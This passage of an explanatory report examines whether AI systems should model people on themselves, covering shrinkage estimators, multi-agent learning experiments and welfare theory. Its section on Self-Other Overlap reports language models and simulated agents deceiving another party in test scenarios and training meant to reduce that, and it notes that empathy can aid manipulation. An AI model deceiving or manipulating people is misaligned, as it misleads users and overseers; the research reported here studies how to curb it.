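| Observations of Ben | Expected squared error without projection | Expected squared error at w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
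| 10 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.25 |

When the assistant has observed Ben once, projecting its own preferences onto him halves the error. After three observations, projection makes no difference. After a hundred, nearly all of the remaining error comes from the assistant's own preferences.

Observing more people does not solve this problem. If the assistant observes n people once each and averages its projected estimates, the chance errors tend to cancel out, but every estimate is still biased towards a. The average is off by w times the distance between a and the people's true average ideal, however large n is. Under Dawes's rule, by contrast, the weight on one's own choice falls towards zero as the number of other people grows.

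### Estimating several people at once

The assistant can do better by estimating the weight from the data. In 1961, the statisticians Willard James and Charles Stein published a method for estimating several quantities together. *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and Its Generalizations*, by Efron and Morris, reviews the method and uses it to predict the batting averages of 18 baseball players from their first 45 times at bat in 1970.

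The version in Stanford University's *STATS 50 Regression to the mean* pulls every estimate towards zero, but one can measure distances from any other fixed point instead, including the assistant's own taste. The method then becomes partial projection with

w = (n − 2)s / Σ(e_i − a)²,

where the sum runs over all n people. It assumes that the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with the same known variance. With at least three people, the expected total squared error is then lower than without projection, whatever the people's true tastes are. The formula gives a small weight when people's estimated tastes are far from the assistant's, and a larger one when they are close. With ten people, s = 1 and a sum of 40, w is 0.2. If the sum is 800, w is only 0.01.

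The guarantee holds for any fixed point, including a number the assistant picked at random before seeing the data, so it doesn't favour self-projection in particular and is no evidence that the assistant resembles people. The size of the improvement does depend on that resemblance, and the improvement can be tiny.

The guarantee also covers only the total error, so the error for one person can rise. Suppose nine visitors share the assistant's ideal exactly and Dana's is six spoonfuls away, with s = 1. The expected total error falls from 10 to about 8.5. For each of the nine it falls from 1 to about 0.7, but for Dana it rises from 1 to about 2.4. Whether this is an improvement depends on whether the assistant may serve one person worse in order to serve nine better, which the theorem does not address.

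The assistant can use something other than its own taste as the fixed point. Skeptric's *A Reading Guide to Stein’s Paradox* includes a version that pulls each estimate towards the average of all the estimates. This version needs at least four people, and it replaces n − 2 with n − 3 because the average is estimated from the same data. The following totals for ten visitors, again with s = 1, are this report's own calculations.

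| Visitors' true ideals | No adjustment | Towards the assistant's taste | Towards the visitors' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the same as the assistant's | 10 | 2 | 3 |
| All five spoonfuls from the assistant's | 10 | about 9.75 | 3 |

An assistant that does not know how typical it is of the visitors should usually do better by using their average, which adds a little error if the assistant is typical but removes a lot if it is not. The problem remains for unusual people, however. In the example with Dana, pulling her estimate towards the group's average still raises her expected error to about 2.1, and only more evidence about Dana herself would reliably reduce it.

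## Which learning algorithms have used the self as a model of others, and what happened?

An agent that models other people on itself can use its beliefs, its experience of where its actions lead, and its way of turning goals into actions, as well as its preferences. It could assume that Dana turns goals into actions the same way it does and still recognise that she wants something quite different.

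### Copying the reasoning and inferring the goal

In *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Raileanu, Denton and colleagues built agents that infer another player's goal by finding what goal would have led the agents themselves to make the same moves. In their method, Self Other-Modeling, each agent has a neural network that takes in the game state, the agent's own goal and its guess at the other player's goal, and outputs a probability for each possible action.

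After the other player moves, the agent runs the same network from that player's position, with the two goals swapped, to estimate how likely it would have been to make that move itself. It then adjusts its guess about the other player's goal, usually in ten small steps, to make the observed move more probable. The network itself changes only at the end of a game, in response to the agent's own reward.

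The researchers tested the method in three grid games in which the players could see everything except each other's goals and could not communicate. In the first, two players collect coins of three colours, and each player has one assigned colour. If the players together collect A coins of the first player's colour, B of the second player's and C of the third colour, both receive

A² + B² − C².

Each player therefore benefits from collecting the other's colour, but first has to find out which colour that is.

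The three baselines were an agent with no model of the other player, an agent that predicted the other's next move with an extra output of its own network, and an agent that used a separate network for this prediction. The two predicting agents were right about half the time, yet all three baselines collected as many coins of the useless colour as of the other player's colour. Agents with Self Other-Modeling collected significantly more of the other player's colour than of the useless one. They earned more than every baseline, but less than an agent that was given the other player's goal.

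The second game was competitive. Each player needed certain ingredients for a recipe, but there were only enough for one player to finish. Self Other-Modeling won about 75–80% of games against the baselines, which won about 15–20%. In the third game, one player had to hold down a switch while the other went through a door. The advantage was smaller, partly because an agent had to learn both roles before it could use its own policy to interpret the other's behaviour. Across the three games, the agents correctly identified the other player's goal and kept to that answer until the end in roughly 60–80% of episodes.

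In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, the agent assumes that the other player has the same planner as itself and infers that player's reward function. This is one way to supply an assumption that, according to their theorem, cannot be learned from behaviour alone. The assumption was fairly safe in these games because the goals came from short lists of three colours, four recipes and five doors, and the recipe players had all practised on an easier version until they succeeded about 90% of the time. Ben's preferences might be harder to infer. If he orders coffee out of habit, an assistant that never acts out of habit will conclude that he wants it. Raileanu and colleagues left cases where the other player is unlike the agent to later work.

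A system that already knows a person's goal can also assume that the person shares its beliefs. Shvo and McIlraith compared an empathetic assistant with a sympathetic one, which made this assumption when it recommended a crowded bus to Alice. They gave both assistants her destination and used planning software to compute the advice. Neither assistant learned from watching her, although the paper suggests that a later system could infer her goal from her behaviour.

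In another of the study's scenarios, Alice is walking to a friend's house after dark and would rather feel safe than arrive sooner. The empathetic assistant suggests a well-lit, busy route. The sympathetic one has the right goal for Alice but ranks the routes wrongly, and suggests a faster one that is dark and deserted. Copying a model of the world can therefore also copy some preferences, if the model includes how undesirable each route is.

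### Copying the values

*Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (2019) copies values directly. In Q-learning, an agent learns a function Q(s, a), which estimates how much reward it will eventually collect if it takes action a in state s. The paper's algorithm, Empathic DQN, learns this function from the agent's own rewards in the usual way. At each step it also constructs an imaginary state s̄, in which the agent and its neighbour have traded places, and uses Q to estimate how good that state would be. It then trains a second network, which chooses the agent's actions, towards

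β × (the agent's own value) + (1 − β) × γ × max Q(s̄, a).

Here max means the value of the best available action, γ is a discount on later rewards, and β is the selfishness parameter. The agent observes the neighbour's position but nothing about what the neighbour wants.

In one test, a robot shares a room with a cat that moves at random. The robot earns one point for every step it keeps working, up to 500 steps. When the two collide, whichever was above or to the right harms the other. A harmed robot stops working, and a harmed cat leaves the room. The robot's reward doesn't include the cat's welfare, but the robot learns that collisions are bad for it, and it can apply this lesson to the cat by evaluating the situation with their positions swapped.

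The researchers compared Empathic DQN with an ordinary Q-learning agent and with one that lost 100 points for harming the cat. Over five runs of each method, less selfish robots harmed the cat less. They also learned more slowly and survived less well, because harming the cat removes the only danger in the room. They still eventually learned to survive without harming it.

The other test put a robot and a randomly moving human among nine batteries. For each of them, the first battery they collected was worth 1.0, the second 0.9, the third 0.8 and so on. Less selfish robots left more batteries for the human. The split was most equal at β = 0.5, when the robot gave both sides equal weight. At β = 0.25, the robot ended up with less than the human.

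Both tests favour the method because the other party resembles the robot. Collisions harm the cat as well as the robot, and the researchers assumed that the human values batteries on exactly the robot's scale. The results therefore show that an agent can act on projected values, but not what happens when the values differ. The paper acknowledges this, noting that a robot may get a reward for plugging itself into a wall, which would do nothing for a cat, and that two people may disagree about whether a food is delicious or disgusting. It suggests letting the other party signal when something has gone badly for it, so that the agent can learn where its empathy fails. The agent also needed hand-written code to swap places with the other party, and it could construct the cat's view even when the cat was out of sight.

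Hewson's place-swapping rule for language models came with a training algorithm but no experiment. The model replies to a message, writes the person's next message itself, and trains on the reward it projects onto the person. The person contributes only the conversation so far. If the model is wrong about how the person would respond, nothing in this loop corrects it.

Hewson suspects that training on human approval also damages a model's ability to take another person's perspective. He suggests that the model learn the person's policy and rewards from what the person does, using parts of the network largely separate from those that produce its own behaviour. This would remove most of the self-projection from the proposal. Work on artificial agents has continued, including that of Mohamed and colleagues (2026).

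### Valuing others' situations without one's own goals

In *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination and Theory of Mind*, Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025) criticise Empathic DQN for assuming that the agent and the other party have similar tasks. Their agent still judges the other party's situation from its own experience, but it leaves out its own task when doing so.

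The agent invents N reward functions by assigning random numbers between 0 and 1 to actions in states. As it moves around, it learns a value function Q_i for each of them, and so finds out how much of each imaginary reward it could collect from any position. To judge how an action a affects someone else, it calculates

R_emp = the average over i of [Q_i(s_other, a) − Q_i(s_other, ∅)],

where s_other is the state from the other's perspective and ∅ means doing nothing. A similar term penalises actions that reduce what the agent itself could achieve under the random rewards. This discourages it from damaging its surroundings. The agent then learns to maximise a weighted combination of these two terms and its actual reward.

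The test is based on a Chinese story in which the boy Sima Guang smashes a water vat to save a child who has fallen in. The agent gets 1 point for reaching a target and loses 0.01 for each step. It gets nothing for rescuing people or for leaving vats intact. An agent that enters a vat is stuck there until the episode ends, which gives it experience of being trapped.

Random rewards make being trapped look bad for almost any purpose. This report's own simplified calculation shows why. The largest of k random numbers between 0 and 1 averages k/(k + 1). A trapped agent can still choose among six actions, so the best reward it can get averages about 0.86. If a free agent can reach ten positions with six actions in each, it has 60 choices, and its best reward averages about 0.98. Smashing the vat therefore raises the estimated value of the trapped person's situation, even though the estimate uses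 no information about what that person wants.

The researchers compared the full method with an agent rewarded only for reaching the target, in six versions of the environment. The following figures are averages over the last 100 training episodes.

| Situation | Measure | Target reward only | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vat on the route, nobody inside | Vats left intact | 3.8% | 99.2% |
| Person in a vat on the route | People rescued | 98.7% | 99.8% |
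| Person in a vat beside the route | People rescued | 0% | 99.8% |
| Several vats, rescue needs a detour | People rescued | 3.5% | 99.7% |

In the second row, the ordinary agent rescued nearly everyone because the vat was in its way, so a rescue is not by itself evidence of an empathic motive. Empathic DQN also did well when the trapped person was close to the shortest route, but did poorly when a rescue required a detour. Tong and colleagues conclude that its empathy is too weak.

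With the empathy term removed from the method, the agent rescued almost nobody. With only the penalty for side effects removed, it still rescued people but smashed nearly every empty vat between it and the target.

The approach avoids assuming that others share the agent's task, but it replaces their preferences with the general standard that being able to reach more is better. This resembles designs that deliberately preserve people's options. The agent could not tell somebody who had climbed into a vat to hide from somebody who had fallen in, and it would smash the vat in either case. The people in these tests don't move and have no goals, so the tests cannot reveal such mistakes.

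### Making a model's representations of self and others more alike

A different approach, introduced in 2024 by AE Studio's *Self-Other Overlap*, trains models to have similar internal representations when they reason about themselves and about others, without losing performance. The main aim is to reduce deception. To deceive someone, a model has to keep its own knowledge and goals separate from what it is trying to make that person believe, and the researchers hope that weakening this separation will make deception harder.

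Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, tested the method on language models. They wrote pairs of prompts that differ only in whom they concern. In one prompt the model plans to steal an object and has to suggest a room to itself, and in the other Bob plans to steal it and the model has to suggest a room to Bob. The model processes both prompts, and the researchers record its activations, the numbers a layer of the network produces, at one chosen layer. The training loss is

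the mean of (A_self − A_other)²,

where A_self and A_other are the activations for the two prompts. Training adjusts the model to make this difference smaller. It never rewards or penalises an answer.

In the main test, the model is in a house with a burglar called Bob. One room contains a cheap object and another an expensive one, and only the model knows which is where. Both want to steal the expensive object, and Bob asks the model where it is. The researchers count an answer as deceptive if it sends him to the cheap object. They trained each model five times from different random starting points and tested every trained version on 250 examples, with objects and rooms that had not appeared in training.

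| Model | Deceptive answers before training | When asked to be honest | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 73.6% | 73.2% | 17.3% |
| Gemma, 27 billion | 100% | 100% | 9.4% |
| CalmeRys, 78 billion | 100% | 100% | 2.7% |

Scores on a general test of ability stayed about the same for Mistral and fell slightly for the other two models, from 8.81 to 8.40 and from 8.96 to 8.5.

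The effect partly carried over to new stories. In a treasure hunt, deception fell from about 100% to zero in the two larger models, Gemma and CalmeRys, but stayed at 99.7% in Mistral. In an escape room, it fell to 6.6% in Gemma, 0.5% in CalmeRys and 59.2% in Mistral.

In an earlier version of the paper, for a 2024 workshop, Carauleanu and colleagues tested only Mistral and used a loss that compared the model's output probabilities instead of its activations. Deception fell from 95.2% to 15.9% in the burglar story. It fell to 57.8% in the treasure hunt but hardly fell in the escape room, where it was still 94.6%. So for Mistral, the smallest model, the story in which training helped least depended on the version of the method. Some of Mistral's honest answers also came with odd explanations. In one, it gave Bob the correct room but added that the plastic fork in the other room was a decoy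 to mislead people.

The tests don't show whether the models became more honest or only began to answer Bob's question as if it were their own. If asked to suggest a room to itself, a model that wants the expensive object should name the room that contains that object. Training that makes the Bob prompt resemble the prompt about itself will tend to produce the same answer for Bob, which happens to be honest. Bob wants what the model wants in the burglar story, the treasure hunt and the escape room, so none of them shows what a trained model would do if Bob preferred the plastic fork.

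The same group ran an experiment with simple simulated agents. A blue agent knows which of two landmarks is the goal, and a red agent, which doesn't know, follows it. The researchers first rewarded the blue agent for luring the red one to the false landmark, then applied overlap training while keeping that reward. The blue agent then behaved much more like one that had never had a reason to deceive. But the "self" activations came from scenes in which the red agent was out of range, and the "other" activations came from the same scenes with the red agent nearby. Overlap training pushes the blue agent to process both in the same way, so the luring may have stopped because the blue agent was taking less notice of the red one.

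### The coffee objection

If Ben wants coffee, he needs the assistant to bring him coffee, not to want coffee for itself. An assistant that wanted coffee might take his. Overlap between self and other therefore seems to be the wrong goal whenever a helper and the person it helps should have different things.

A related problem for self-projection is that the difference between A_self and A_other shrinks by the same amount whether the assistant's representation of Ben moves towards its representation of itself or the reverse. Suppose the assistant represents itself as wanting tea and Ben as wanting coffee. Training that brings these representations together could leave it wanting coffee, or believing that Ben wants tea. The second result would be outcome projection, and no term in the loss penalizes it more than the first. This has not mattered in the deception tests because the wants were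 identical. It could matter in later work, where Carauleanu and colleagues propose increasing the overlap between a model's representations of its own preferences and of a user's.

The researchers respond to the general worry by saying that they aim to preserve the distinctions that tasks require. In the experiment with simulated agents, a second term in the loss penalised departures from the agent's original movements, which kept the training from pushing overlap too far. The language models' training had no such term. Instead, the researchers changed a single layer and used prompts specific to one kind of situation. They expect larger experiments to add a term that protects performance.

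They also tested whether the models could still distinguish themselves from Bob. In the test, the model and Bob have seen the same object in different places, and the model has to say where Bob thinks the object is. After training, Mistral and Gemma still answered correctly every time, and CalmeRys 95.2% of the time. This is good evidence that the training had not completely merged the model with Bob, but the test is about beliefs, and the coffee objection is about wants. A comparable test would give Bob and the model different tastes and ask the model to choose for him. In a comment on its original post, AE Studio also acknowledged that ensuring words like "you" activate the right model of the self is an open problem.

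### Does modelling others with oneself lead to caring about them?

Hopes for these designs often rest on a broader argument that a mind that uses its own machinery to understand others will tend to care about them. Kaj Sotala, who writes about psychology and AI safety, made a version of this argument in 2023 and called it the preference fulfilment hypothesis. He suggests that people get through everyday social life by simulating one another, for instance to predict how a stranger in a shop will react. Such a simulation also predicts what the other person would like. He proposes that people have a drive to value the outcomes they predict others would prefer, and that much of what we call love or kindness consists of this drive. An AI system that follows instructions well also has to simulate people's preferences, so it would already have most of what kindness requires. If Sotala is right,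 kindness may be fairly easy to produce in a capable system.

Steven Byrnes, who studies how brain-like AI could be made safe, has proposed a mechanism for how this works in people. When Dana thinks about Ben's disappointment, she uses the same brain machinery that produces her own, so she briefly has a faint version of the feeling. Evolutionarily old parts of the brain cannot interpret her thought about Ben, but they may be able to detect the faint feeling and trigger an inborn reaction, such as distress that he is unhappy. In this account, separate circuitry produces the reaction, and different circuitry could respond to the same feeling with envy, or with pleasure at a rival's bad luck. An engineer who copied only the shared machinery into an AI would therefore have no reason to expect it to care about others.

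Carauleanu and colleagues cite neuroscience evidence linking self-other overlap to altruism. People who have performed extreme acts of altruism show more overlap than others between the anterior insula's responses to their own distress and to other people's. People with psychopathic traits show less overlap in response to pain. These are correlations in humans, who presumably have whatever inborn reactions Byrnes has in mind, so we can't infer from them what overlap would do in a system without those reactions.

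The recipe game is a clear counterexample to the simplest form of the argument. Its agents understood their opponents entirely by simulating them with their own policy, and used what they learned to take the ingredients first. Shvo and McIlraith likewise warn that empathy can help a system manipulate people. Sotala's hypothesis is consistent with this result because it requires a drive as well as a simulation, but that drive still has to be explained or built.

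### Which designs project preferences?

Only some of these designs involve self-projection.

| Design | Copied from the system | Learned or given about the other | Projects its own preferences? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self Other-Modeling | How goals lead to actions | Goal, inferred from actions | No |
| Sympathetic assistant | Model of the world, including costs | Goal | Partly, for the means |
| Empathic DQN | Value of each situation | Position | Yes |
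| Hewson's kind model | Rewards and policy | Conversation so far | Yes |
| Self-imagination (Tong and colleagues) | Experience of what is reachable | Position | No, it uses random goals |
| Self-other overlap | Internal representations | Nothing explicit | Untested where wants differ |

Empathic DQN and Hewson's model both use place-swapping projection, applying the system's own goals to others. Self Other-Modeling reuses only the reasoning that links goals to actions, so its success in the coin and recipe games is not evidence that people share a system's goals. If anything, it suggests the opposite, because the agents did better by discovering that the other player's goal differed from their own.

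## Does self-projection leave everyone worse off than they could be?

A system can misjudge people without making all of them worse off. If visitors have to share a pot of tea, those who wanted coffee will be disappointed, but the tea is Pareto-inferior to a pot of coffee only if no visitor prefers tea. Whether self-projection produces Pareto-inferior outcomes depends mostly on whether people have to share one outcome or can each have their own. The arithmetic below is this report's own unless a source is named.

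### One choice for everybody

Suppose the assistant projects its liking for tea onto n visitors and orders a shared pot, and every visitor has a definite preference. A single tea drinker is enough to make the order Pareto-optimal, which means that it is not Pareto-inferior. If tastes are independent and each visitor is equally likely to prefer either drink, the chance that all of them prefer coffee is

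(1/2)^n.

The chance that projection leaves everyone worse off than necessary is one in two for a single visitor, one in four for Ben and Dana, and less than one in a thousand for ten visitors. In a large and varied group, it will almost never happen. But avoiding that outcome is a low standard, because serving a pot of tea meets it even when nine out of ten visitors want coffee.

The risk is higher when some visitors don't care which drink they get. If each visitor has a 50% chance of being indifferent and a 25% chance of preferring each drink, tea is Pareto-inferior to coffee whenever nobody prefers tea and somebody prefers coffee. For ten visitors, the chance of this is 0.75^10 − 0.5^10, or about 5.5%. A longer menu also raises the chance that some drink suits everyone better than tea. With m drinks and n visitors who rank them independently and at random, that chance is at most (m − 1)/2^n,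 which is still below 1% for ten drinks and ten visitors.

### Needs that people share and the system lacks

It may be fair to assume that people's preferences about drinks are independent of each other, but this is a poor assumption about needs. Suppose the assistant also controls the heating, and it ranks an office at 12 degrees above one at 21 because computers run better in the cold. People differ in how warm they like a room, but almost all of them do badly at 12 degrees. The chance that all of a hundred people would be worse off is then about the same as the chance that a given person would be.

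To put a number on this, let r be the share of choices that involve a need common to all people. The system lacks the need, so it picks the option people want only half the time. In the remaining choices tastes are independent and evenly split. The chance of a Pareto-inferior choice is then

r/2 + (1 − r)/2^n.

If one choice in ten involves a shared need, the chance never falls below 5%, however many people the choice affects. The choices in that 5% may also matter more than most, since shared needs include air, sleep and food.

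Tastes can also be related in a weaker way. In the urn example used to explain Dawes's rule, every possible share of people who prefer coffee is equally likely. The chance that n people all prefer coffee is then 1/(n + 1), which falls much more slowly than (1/2)^n as n grows. If the assistant got its taste for tea by copying a randomly chosen person, the chance drops to 2/((n + 1)(n + 2)), because its taste is then evidence that some people prefer tea.

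| People affected | Independent, evenly split tastes | Unknown share, system unrelated to people | Unknown share, system copies a random person | Shared need in one choice out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 33% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 33% | 17% | 27.5% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 9% | 1.5% | 5.1% |
| 100 | almost 0 | 1% | 0.02% | 5.0% |

The reassuring result for large groups depends on people differing in ways that matter to the choice. Where they are alike, the system has to resemble them, however many people there are.

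### Goods that people can divide

When the café sells tea and coffee by the cup, ordering tea for everyone is Pareto-inferior if even one visitor prefers coffee, because that visitor could have coffee without leaving anyone else worse off. With independent and evenly split tastes, the chance of this is 1 − (1/2)^n for n visitors, or more than 99.9% for ten. The assistant makes the same mistake as when everyone must share one drink, but with separate cups a larger group makes a Pareto-inferior order more likely instead of less.

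Drinks are an easy case because the café can make as many of each as anyone wants. The problem persists when supply is fixed and giving one person more of something means giving another person less. Suppose a system has four apples and four pears to divide between Ann and Ben. Ann values an apple at 3 and a pear at 1, and Ben values an apple at 1 and a pear at 3. An equal split gives each person two apples and two pears, worth 2 × 3 + 2 × 1 = 8. If Ann gets all the apples and Ben all the pears, each gets 4 × 3 = 12. The equal split is therefore Pareto-inferior, and it gives each person a third less than they could have had.

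A place-swapping projector has no reason to prefer the better division. It assumes that an apple is worth the same to Ann as to Ben, so it estimates the same total value for every way of handing out all the fruit, and an equal split is the obvious way to break the tie. If it also assumes that each additional apple is worth a little less than the one before, it ranks the equal split strictly best. The system's own tastes don't change this. A system that loves apples, one that loves pears and one with perfectly average human tastes would all divide the fruit equally, because the mistake is attributing any single set of tastes to both people.

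Now let n people each be equally likely to have Ann's tastes or Ben's, and suppose that an equal split gives everyone some of both fruits. The split is Pareto-inferior as soon as both types are present, since one person of each type could swap an apple for a pear and both would gain. Only a group of one type rules this out, and that has probability 2 × (1/2)^n. The chance that the equal split is Pareto-inferior is therefore

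1 − 2^(1−n).

If each person is equally likely to have either taste, the chance that a group includes both is 50% for two people, 94% for five and 99.8% for ten. If each of the ten instead has a 90% chance of being an apple lover, it falls to about 65%. The equal split is therefore safer when people are likely to share tastes, unlike the shared pot, which became more dangerous.

People can correct this kind of error if the system lets them trade. If Ann gives Ben two pears for two apples, both reach 12. The loss lasts only when people cannot exchange what they receive, as with a meal or a medical treatment, or when finding someone to trade with is too much trouble. This may be partly why recipients of disaster relief usually ask for money.

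### Two givers who project

Ann and Ben might also be the givers, each holding one apple and one pear and giving one fruit to the other. If Ann assumes that Ben shares her tastes, she gives him her apple, the fruit she likes better, and Ben gives her his pear for the same reason. Ann now has two pears and Ben has two apples, so each ends with 2. Each would have had 3 + 1 = 4 if they had kept their own fruit, and 6 if they had given what the other wanted.

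Here projection leaves both parties worse off than doing nothing. When projection is partial, the loss comes all at once rather than gradually. If Ann's estimate of Ben's tastes gives weight w to her own tastes and 1 − w to his true ones, she expects him to value an apple at 1 + 2w and a pear at 3 − 2w. She gives him the pear if w is below one half and the apple if it is above. If Ben reasons the same way, both outcomes drop from 6 to 2 when w passes one half.

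Economists have studied golden rules in games of this sort, usually with givers who know each other's tastes. Bergstrom (2009), in *Ethics, Evolution, and Games among neighbors*, expresses several versions of the rule as payoffs to maximise. Let u(x, y) be the private payoff to someone who does x while a neighbour does y. "Love thy neighbour as thyself" means choosing x to maximise the sum u(x, y) + u(y, x). "Do unto others" means maximising only the neighbour's payoff, u(y, x). A Kantian player maximises u(x, x), their own payoff if the neighbour copied them.

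In his Christmas game, two friends can each buy the other an $80 bottle of scotch that both value at $60. Each is always better off receiving a bottle than not, so followers of "do unto others" buy one. Each gains $60 and pays $80, which leaves both $20 worse off than if neither had bought one. Followers of the other two rules don't buy the scotch. The friends have identical tastes and judge each other perfectly, so the loss comes entirely from ignoring what the gifts cost the giver.

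In the fruit exchange, a giver may be wrong about the other's tastes and may also neglect their own. Bergstrom's rules help to separate these two faults. This table lists the amounts Ann and Ben each end up with.

| What the givers do | If they project their tastes | If they know each other's tastes |
|---|---|---|
| Give exactly one fruit, caring only about the other | 2 | 6 |
| Give anything, caring only about the other | 4 | 4 |
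| Give anything, caring equally about both | 4 if they keep their fruit when undecided | 6 |

In the second row, each giver hands over everything, so they swap baskets. Knowing the other's tastes doesn't help if neither giver keeps anything back. In the third row, Ann projects her own tastes onto Ben, so she thinks he would value her apple and her pear exactly as much as she does. She has no reason to give him either, and both miss the gains from exchange. Without any restriction on gifts, they reach 6 only when they judge each other correctly and also count their own interests.

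### Does caring about others make everyone better off?

Haller (2024), in *Berge equilibrium, altruism and social welfare*, examines what happens when players try to raise each other's payoffs. In a Berge equilibrium, no player would get a higher payoff if the others changed their actions while that player's action stayed the same. In the prisoner's dilemma, selfish players both defect, although both would do better by cooperating. Two players who care only about each other's payoffs cooperate, which leaves both better off than if they had defected.

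Haller's example of the reverse is a couple with a single ticket to a sold-out concert. Each partner knows the other's payoffs, as Bergstrom's friends do, and decides whether to stay in or go out. If both stay in, they get 3 each. If both go out, they have dinner and visit a disco, and get 4 each. If only one goes out, that person attends the concert and gets 8, while the other stays home alone and gets 2. Two selfish partners both go out and get 4 each. Two perfect altruists both stay in, each hoping to leave the concert to the other, and get 3 each.

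*Mutual support in games* (Colman, Körner and colleagues, 2011) describes a happier case, in which a jazz lover and a classical music lover each buy the other a recording as an anniversary present, knowing that they will listen to it together. Altruists who judged each other's tastes correctly would each choose the other's favourite kind of music. If they projected their own tastes instead, each would buy what they wanted to hear, and an observer could not tell generosity from selfishness. This is the equivalence found earlier between outcome projection and the pursuit of one's own goals.

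Even players who care about their combined payoff, and judge it accurately, can both end up worse off if they fail to coordinate. Bergstrom describes a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which "love thy neighbour" players may get stuck in mutual defection. Suppose mutual cooperation pays 3 each and mutual defection pays 2 each, while a lone defector gets 4 and a lone cooperator loses 1. If both are defecting and one switches, the total falls from 4 to 3, so neither switches. Players who followed the Kantian rule, or "do unto others", would both cooperate.

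*Games of Love and Hate* (Ray and Vohra, 2020) identifies conditions under which such losses cannot occur. In its model, each player's payoff depends only on their own action and the other players' payoffs. If payoffs vary continuously with each other and every combination of actions leads to a single stable set of payoffs, every equilibrium is Pareto-optimal. This holds whether the players love one another, hate one another or feel a mix of both.

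This result doesn't cover gifts of fruit or scotch, because they directly change what the recipient has. Projection also violates the result's conditions. Ann is pleased that Ben has an apple because she would like one, so her satisfaction depends on what he has and not on how well off he is. Ray and Vohra call concern for others nonpaternalistic when it works entirely through their payoffs. By that definition, a giver who projects is paternalistic, even if the gift is kindly meant.

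### Harsanyi's theorem

The calculations so far concern outcomes that are certain. Many choices are between lotteries, such as a treatment that may or may not work. A general result about unanimous preferences applies to these choices, and it goes back to Harsanyi's *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues describe how AI researchers have used this result to argue that a system should maximise a weighted sum of human utilities.

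The theorem needs a fixed group of people and several assumptions. Each person ranks lotteries by expected utility, and so does the system. Everybody uses the same probabilities. Finally, whenever every person finds one lottery at least as good as another, the system does too. In the form that Nakamura (2025), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, takes from De Meyer and Mongin, it follows that

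u_0 = a_1 u_1 + a_2 u_2 + … + a_n u_n + b,

where no weight a_i is negative and b is a constant. A benevolent outcome projector chooses exactly as u_0 recommends, so the theorem applies to it directly. Over lotteries, it respects every unanimous preference only if u_0 already is a non-negatively weighted sum of human utilities, up to a constant.

A system can violate this condition even if its favourite option is not Pareto-inferior. Suppose Ben and Dana must share a jug of tea, coffee or water. Ben's utilities are 1 for coffee, 0.8 for water and 0 for tea, and Dana's are 1 for tea, 0.8 for water and 0 for coffee. The assistant's are 1 for tea, 0.5 for coffee and 0 for water. From the full menu it picks tea, which is Dana's favourite and therefore Pareto-optimal. If the only choice is between water and a faulty machine that is equally likely to produce tea or coffee, Ben and Dana both prefer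 water, at 0.8 against an expected 0.5, but the assistant prefers the machine, at an expected 0.75 against 0. Its utilities can be written as a weighted sum of Ben's and Dana's, plus a constant, only with weights of −1.5 for Ben and −1 for Dana, so it chooses as if its goal were to make them worse off.

The condition can be easy to meet in a very diverse population. If people's preferences differ in enough ways, some weighted sum will match almost any u_0, because few lotteries remain on which everyone agrees. The condition is harder to meet when people share a need. If everyone prefers a heated office to a freezing one, any weighted sum that gives somebody a positive weight also ranks the heated office higher. A system that prefers the freezing office cannot match such a sum, however many people the sum includes. The theorem therefore leads to the same worry as the simple probabilities did.

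A system can meet the condition and still be unfair. If u_0 is identical to Dana's utility function, Ben's weight is zero, yet the assistant never goes against a preference they share. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states the theorem with a stronger requirement, that an option must also rank strictly higher if it is strictly better for someone and worse for nobody. This requirement rules out an assistant that ignores Ben whenever Dana is indifferent.

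The theorem still doesn't determine how much each person counts. Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, derive the weights from further conditions, including that the ranking must not depend on who holds which preferences. In one version, the result is a plain sum of utilities, each scaled from 0 for the worst option on the menu to 1 for the best. The same scale was adopted earlier as a convention for adding people's utilities, so anyone who accepts these conditions has a principled defence of it.

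Greaves discusses other objections to Harsanyi's use of the theorem. One is that expected utility theory may be the wrong standard for judging what is best overall. Another is that utilities inferred from choices between lotteries may not measure well-being. The second objection matters less here, because the criticism of self-projection is about what people prefer, and the theorem already holds for preferences.

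### When people disagree about the facts

The assumption of common beliefs matters. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) gives the example of a robot that will look at a cake and then divide it between Alice and Bob, who have to agree on its instructions before anyone has seen the cake. Each values half the cake at 20 and a whole cake at 30. Alice is 90% sure that the cake is red, and Bob is 90% sure that it is green. They could split it, or they could tell the robot to give all of it to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green. By their own beliefs, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 from the second plan and only 20 from the split.

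Critch and Russell prove that a robot maximising a fixed weighted sum of the two utilities cannot carry out this plan, and always does worse by Alice's or Bob's expectations. To be Pareto-optimal by both people's expectations, a robot has to shift weight over time towards the person whose predictions turn out better. Nakamura shows that even small disagreements can cause problems, and that relaxing the usual demands for a complete and consistent ranking does not remove them. Unless there is some set of probabilities that everybody considers most plausible, a system that respects unanimous preferences has to give at least one person no weight.

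It is less clear that we should respect this kind of unanimity. Alice and Bob agree on the bet only because they disagree about the cake. If the true chance of red is q, Alice's real expectation is 30q and Bob's is 30(1 − q). These add up to 30, but the split gives them 40 in total, so at least one of them would do better with the split whatever q is. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) calls such agreement spurious unanimity. Greaves cites an argument by Mongin and d'Aspremont that people have the final say on their tastes, but their factual beliefs deserve less deference.

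A system that split the cake because it had better evidence about the colour would not be projecting, since it would be combining its own probabilities with Alice's and Bob's actual tastes. So when someone complains that a system overruled what everyone wanted, we should ask whether it misjudged their wishes or disagreed with them about the facts.

### Should the system's own satisfaction count?

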